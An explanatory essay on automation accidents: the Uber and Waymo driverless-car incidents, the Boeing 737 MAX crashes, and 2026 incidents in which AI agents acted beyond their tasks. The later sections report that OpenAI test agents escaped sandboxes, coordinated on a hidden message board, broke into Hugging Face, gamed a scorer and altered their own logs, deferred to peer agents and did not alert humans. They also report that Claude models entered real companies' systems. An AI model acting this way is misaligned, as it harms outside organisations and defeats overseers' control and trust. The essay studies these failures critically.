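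Six years later, in April 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) had proposed a programme for evaluating self-driving cars, but only a voluntary one. In July 2026 the federal government was working on requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

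The NTSB also asked Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. Before the crash, Uber did not have to submit even a written statement, because its cars had a person inside. In 2021 Arizona wrote its existing testing process into law, according to Arizona DOT (2025). The NTSB was still awaiting the state's response in April 2026.

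Uber itself did more, going back to two operators, setting up a safety department and installing a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB asked it to finish building a formal system for managing safety risks, which Uber expected to take until 2024. But another developer acquired the division, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the board closed the recommendation in April 2024.

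Uber's chime might have missed many of Vasquez's glances away from the road, because 16 of the 23 in the three minutes before the crash were shorter than three seconds. In 2026, after investigating crashes that involved Ford's driver-assistance system, the NTSB recommended that new cars with partial automation warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time.

### Driverless cars in 2026

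Waymo is one of the companies that now run cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and its staff can advise the cars remotely. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

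Unlike Uber's car, this one stopped while it was uncertain and consulted a worker before going on, but the worker made a mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker got it wrong.

The incident was one of several. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

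A case closer to the one in Tempe occurred on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old ran into the road from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, away from a crosswalk. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately. The child had minor injuries. The car was going less than half as fast as Uber's, so the milder outcome is not good evidence that its software was better. The preliminary report does not state when the car detected the child or how fast it was going when it hit her.

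## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing relied on pilots to correct such a fault, much as Uber relied on its operator, but it left MCAS out of their manuals until the first crash.

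### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It thought it had no time to design a new plane, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which dated from 1967. The previous model's engines were already only 17 inches off the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones farther forward and higher up.

This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test turn in which pilots pull back on the control column. US rules require a smooth transition, but on the MAX pilots felt the resistance slacken. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the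 problem, so Boeing used software.

MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the plane, which means balancing it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) points out that Boeing was using the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the column felt. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had set up the review with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

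MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack appeared too high. The plane had two sensors for that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse its command with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued another command. A sensor stuck at a high value could therefore trigger it repeatedly. To stop it permanently, pilots had to flip two "cutout" switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

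### More power, little new analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the two senior managers of the MAX programme approved a version that also worked at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move farther to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees, about four times the old one. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, which fits the nine- and ten-second commands recorded on the accident flights.

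The inquiries differ on how far Boeing reassessed the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after the redesign or analyse the effects of single or multiple failures. But NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing left the hazard's classification unchanged.

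Both accounts may be right, because the simulator tests were narrow. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A bad angle-of-attack reading also sets off other alarms. Boeing's test pilots faced none of these, so they only had to recognise one fault with fairly clear signs.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. Faults in the top two grades, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", have to be much rarer. For a less common range of flight conditions, Boeing used the "hazardous" grade, which allowed a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-1,000 chance of the plane being in those conditions, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 was low enough to meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review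 objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this calculation.

Some Boeing employees raised the relevant safety questions before the crashes. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had countered the pilot's trimming, an engineer asked whether repeated commands were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, but added that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as both accident crews later did.

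These messages are easier to recognise as early signs of the same weakness now that the outcome is known, and the congressional investigators had roughly 600,000 pages of records to search. Even so, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told them that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He could have learned these basic facts about the design without predicting an accident.

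### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read about 20 degrees too high. According to Malaysiakini, Indonesian investigators found that a Florida repair company had miscalibrated the sensor and saw strong indications that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they installed it.

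MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and helped the crew use the cutout switches. The captain turned the power back on once, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and finished the flight with manual trim. He reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the stabiliser movement or the use of the switches, so the next crew did not have the most useful clue to the problem.

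A cockpit alert should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of MAX planes it did not work because Boeing's supplier had linked it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, still described the alert as working.

As flight 610 took off on the morning of 29 October, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's altitude and later its speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew reversed the movement with the trim switches, but about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

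The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. Nothing in the recordings suggests that they knew why the nose-down commands had stopped. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Each time, the captain used the switches to bring the nose back up. He was keeping the plane under control, but he had to repeat this correction while dealing with the alarms and talking to air traffic control.

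Near the end the captain handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches more briefly and did not fully undo the last few commands. Such shortfalls add up, so a pilot who reverses only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command leaves the stabiliser three degrees out of position after three commands. *lion air flight 610*, an unsigned online summary, reports that the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force near the end. The plane hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off.

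The captain handed over the controls, but the first officer also needed to know that the nose-down commands would keep coming and that each one needed a long correction. The captain may have been making those corrections without recognizing the pattern himself. The crew's authority to stop MCAS had little practical value because neither pilot used the cutout switches.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610, 29 October | Ethiopian 302, 10 March |
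|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | 59.2° higher |
| First MCAS command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Use of cutout switches | Off after several commands, on again briefly, then off | None | Off after two commands, apparently on again near the end |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after 13 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

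### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to be using these times as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. A pilot who took 10 seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

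The review team found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure dated back decades, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". From 2015 to 2018, Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS's requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing shared the finding with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving the FAA these documents and said it had not been required to.

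One slow response in a simulator showed that a few extra seconds could turn a "major" fault into a catastrophic one, though it could not show how often airline pilots would be that slow. The test took place more than three years before Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and the result was reason enough to test more pilots, including some who did not expect the fault. On Ethiopian 302, the captain began to counter the first MCAS command about three seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it began.

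The pilots also had several alarms to interpret at once. The usual response to a stall warning is to lower the nose, but MCAS was already pushing it too low. Disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings call for other checklists. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The FAA had exempted the MAX from the requirement to have such a system after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

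The NTSB compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude at night. One pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled, and the crew never regained control, although valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. French investigators found that the series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or choose the right procedure. Flight 447's pilots were not ready to take over when the autopilot disconnected, whereas the MAX pilots were already flying by hand while MCAS kept changing the trim without their input.

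### Why the manuals left MCAS out

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

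MCAS put this goal at risk. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moved the stabiliser automatically. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

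Boeing denied hiding MCAS and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed it to regulators and customers, naming it and describing it as new. MCAS was also technically part of the speed trim system. Another argument for the omission came from Boeing's safety case. If an MCAS fault looked like any other runaway stabiliser, pilots could follow the same procedure without knowing the cause.

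That argument fails if pilots do not recognise the fault. Pilots might expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously, but MCAS kept stopping and starting again. A pilot who had read about MCAS would have been more likely to connect the repeated movements with one cause. The omission also affected the regulator, because the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS. The money gave Boeing a strong reason not to question its assumption about pilots, though it does not prove that anyone knowingly accepted a danger.

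### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to MAX operators. The FAA described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do, without naming MCAS, and told pilots to cut power to the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian 302's crew therefore had information that the Lion Air crew lacked. The voice recorder captured them discussing the switches, and they cut the trim power soon after the second MCAS command.

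By then the plane was out of trim. The captain had only partly countered the first command. He fully reversed the second, but part of the first remained uncorrected. With the electric motor off, the pilots had to keep pulling on the column or turn the trim wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn the faster the plane flies and the farther it is out of trim, and the plane was flying very fast because the engines were still near take-off power.

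Two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had turned the power back on. Restoring power also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. It did so five seconds later, and the plane dived.

The procedure worked best if pilots used the electric switches to get the plane back in trim before cutting power to the trim motor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to make sure the manual emphasised this. The review also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, so pilots using it could not have felt how hard the wheel might be to turn.

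### What the inquiries found

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on Lion Air 610 in October 2019. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) relates that the report listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing's assumptions about pilots, its reliance on one sensor and the missing guidance on MCAS. Others concerned the sensor's repair, the incomplete log and the crew. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) mentions lapses in training and poor coordination in the cockpit. The investigators listed these factors together, which avoided having to choose between the plane and its pilots as the cause, but the list gives little idea of how much each factor mattered.

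The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the FAA had approved the plane. Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across several documents and did not update some of them as the system changed. The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The review team thought that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also warned that a plane can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because rules cannot cover every way complex systems interact.

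The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, before either final accident report was published. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers, when they assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a fault, to consider every alarm that might accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and standards for systems that show pilots what to do first. The board was concerned that three crews had responded to the same kind of fault in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions, though it was careful not to judge the crews.

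The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure issued the harshest report, accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, in language more partisan than a safety board's. But the report relied heavily on Boeing's emails and interviews with senior managers, which provided much of what is known about the training contract and the 2012 simulator test.

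The MAX was grounded for 20 months. In its review of the changes, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also issues only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too high. These changes make the plane depend much less on how quickly pilots respond.

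### The dispute over Ethiopia's final report

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and described the system as unrecoverable. The NTSB and France's safety board, the BEA, took part in the investigation, and each published objections.

The two boards agreed that the probable cause should include MCAS but thought it should also include the crew's actions. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered if they had used the electric trim fully and reduced thrust, and that the airline had not prepared them properly for the procedure. The BEA also criticised the captain's attempts, before MCAS activated, to engage the autopilot during a stall warning instead of following the procedures for that warning and for unreliable airspeed.

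Investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the failure to electrical problems that had existed since the plane was new, while the NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's external vane.

The disagreement about the crew was mainly over which hypothetical change to the flight to consider. Without the MCAS fault, the plane would almost certainly not have crashed. It would probably also have survived if the pilots had trimmed fully and slowed down early on. Under the definition used by Australia's safety board, both the fault and the crew's handling of trim and speed would count as contributing factors.

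Ethiopia and the NTSB also each had an interest in whether the design or the crew was blamed. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and approved the plane. The NTSB has the stronger case that the crew could have recovered, because the Lion Air crew of 28 October had landed safely with a similar fault. But that crew had a third pilot to help and a smaller sensor error. Ethiopia's emphasis on the design is more useful for preventing accidents. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots what to do, and a second crew still could not do it in time.

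## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation, communicated with one another without permission and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had cut them off and announced the break-in.

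The software on the 737 MAX kept repeating its one narrow task because of a false reading. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, chose their own steps, and hundreds of them joined an attack outside their assigned task.

Two detailed reports came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers studied what the agents did and why, within a scope that OpenAI set.

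### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack and what safeguards it needs before release. According to METR, the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

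Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs had this problem. OpenAI found that none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's scorer did not check how a model got the flag, so both figures could be right if models sometimes got it without using the specified weakness.

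OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct access to the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

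OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. It also ran the test without the standing instructions and automatic reviews it uses in its products, and without the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' written reasoning. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to remove the filters, but a monitor that did not intervene would not have lowered the models' scores. Uber had similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

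METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

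### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face. But according to METR's investigation, within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face at least partly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

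METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified their reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 to get task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 joined to help other agents. When METR assigned each agent one main motive, it was understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%.

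An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it in detail. They also found the two leading motives hard to tell apart in many cases, so OpenAI's first account was more incomplete than wrong.

The agents wrongly believed that something would check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the one they had. They cheated despite expecting a check, and that expectation led them to put far more work into hiding the cheating, including altering some records of their own actions. Developers who rely on the threat of a check may get the same result if their agents think they can beat it.

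Many agents also did things that could not help their own scores. They shared discoveries freely, and some agreed, so that other agents could learn from the results, to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

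### What the agents wrote about exceeding their task

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that recorded the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. In them, agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

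OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion to the technical report, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. The second agent had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first, but the first treated the message as permission. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI's training for teamwork might explain why agents took instructions from each other, though METR did not investigate this.

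Some agents refused to take part. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others objected only to particular tactics. For example, when one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed. METR thought the vetoing agent was probably also taking part in the attack. Overall, METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did.

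METR searched all of its transcripts and found between three and six (less than 0.5%) in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. None of these agents did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it ("We can notify? No user"), though METR found that they did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

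The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, because they were mainly worried about the automated scorer. Most of the evidence against them was in what they wrote, where anyone reading it would have seen it.

### Warnings from May to July

A precursor is an event or test result that showed the same weakness as a later accident. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several precursors, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Nearly everything known about these precursors comes from OpenAI, because almost all of METR's transcripts date from 7 July or later.

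| Date | What happened | Who knew what | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the internet access | Presumably whoever ran the training; OpenAI has not said whether the team told them |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert during an ExploitGym run | On-call responders traced the activity to agents that were using a message board and reaching beyond their sandboxes | The on-call staff could have called for a stop, but advised that the run did not need to stop |
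| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it; the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its importance | The responders, who took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt service | The response team knew about the takeover, but its leaders still did not understand how agents were communicating | Whoever approved the restart; OpenAI has not named the person or team |
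| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Responders linked it to ExploitGym but not yet to Hugging Face | The responders, who began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company | Both companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident | The responders, who blocked the test completely |

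The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. It came two weeks before agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the responders correctly worked out what was happening. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for letting the run continue. They may have thought that signs of hacking were normal in a hacking test, a judgement that is easier to criticise now that the outcome is known. But each agent was supposed to attack one assigned program alone, so messages between agents were enough to show that the isolation had failed, even if the hacking looked normal.

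Knight Capital's staff did not read the emails that pointed to their faulty server, whereas OpenAI's staff read the alert and understood much of it. But when the shared service failed a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about a message board that an internal team had seen in May and on-call responders had identified in June.

They treated the outage as a security flaw. Their teams blocked the route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. These repairs were reasonable, but they left the agents' reasons for attacking the service unchanged. By the day after the tests restarted, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

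Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. The technical report does not mention anyone checking at that point whether OpenAI's agents were involved, although the company had been dealing with a takeover by its agents less than two weeks before.

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how serious these omissions were. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's companion article says "should have". "Should have" fits the June alert better, because staff had enough information then to justify at least a pause.

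### A rare accident or a general tendency?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

There is good evidence that all three mattered. Nearly all of the discussion on the board was about the unsolved tasks, and agents were more likely to join it the longer they were allowed to reason. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the setup and standing instructions from its products could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has found no other case as severe.

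Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI was wrong to see the problem as mostly prosaic. He also complained that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, though the companion article quotes some.

The strongest evidence for a general tendency comes from OpenAI itself. In May, agents began trying to get around their restrictions during tasks that were not hacking tests. One was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, and another needed a missing protein database. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as the run progressed, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared data with one another without permission.

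Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score, which taught the model to do more of the same. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

The behaviour also appeared in more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the July attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next planned release, regained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR added that other companies' agents had reportedly done so too. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern because that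 was outside its scope.

OpenAI's three events help explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, but they don't explain why agents were breaking rules, since agents had already done that during ordinary training. The events are also not especially rare. OpenAI acknowledges that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to make sure every task can be solved as intended, and it trains models to be persistent because customers benefit from persistence.

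Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough in a test this large. Applied directly to the 700 agents in the attack, that reduction would leave about seven. The number could have been lower, because many agents joined only after others had made progress. But one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds followed within hours.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful results. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

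OpenAI began rebuilding its sandboxes so that a single failure would no longer let an agent out. High-risk work must now run behind two independent layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet. Some of this work can still get selected internet content from a cached service.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Faster detection alone would also have been of limited use, given what happened to the alert in June.

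A new rule for the most severe alerts addresses that problem more directly. Responders have 30 minutes after the monitoring system pages them to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule makes staff justify continuing and, like the trading limits that Knight lacked, does not require anyone to understand the fault before acting.

The rule would have helped in June only if OpenAI had rated that alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still working out how severe to rate each kind of behaviour, and was developing tools that could stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

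OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the right gaps, because OpenAI's own account does not make clear who had that authority in May and on 7 July. But much of the plan described work still under way, so it does not show that the new arrangements would be effective during an incident.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of automated graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is training models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. Neither of its August publications describes a channel for an agent to report what other agents are doing. Such a channel would have removed one reason agents gave for staying silent, though few had thought of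 reporting anything.

### Findings from the wider review

OpenAI then looked for similar behaviour in other tests and training runs. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during unrelated tests. It had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

According to the technical report, agents in a separate training run had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the earlier case had already shown that its agents would use a stranger's account to get what they needed for a task.

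OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page with updates from July to September, still describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found. OpenAI writes that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It now regards break-ins as only one way such behaviour can affect outsiders.

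## Claude's unauthorised actions on real systems, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, in one case as early as January. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had forced their way out of isolation, Claude used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic at first blamed mainly that mistake, but six weeks later it put much more blame on the models.

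### The first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the ones that went wrong. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access.

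The July report covered the first three cases below. Anthropic found the fourth in August.

| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software on a public registry and entered a security company's database | As simulated | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its assigned target shut down | As part of the exercise, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
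| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the systems of a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and took user data | As real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

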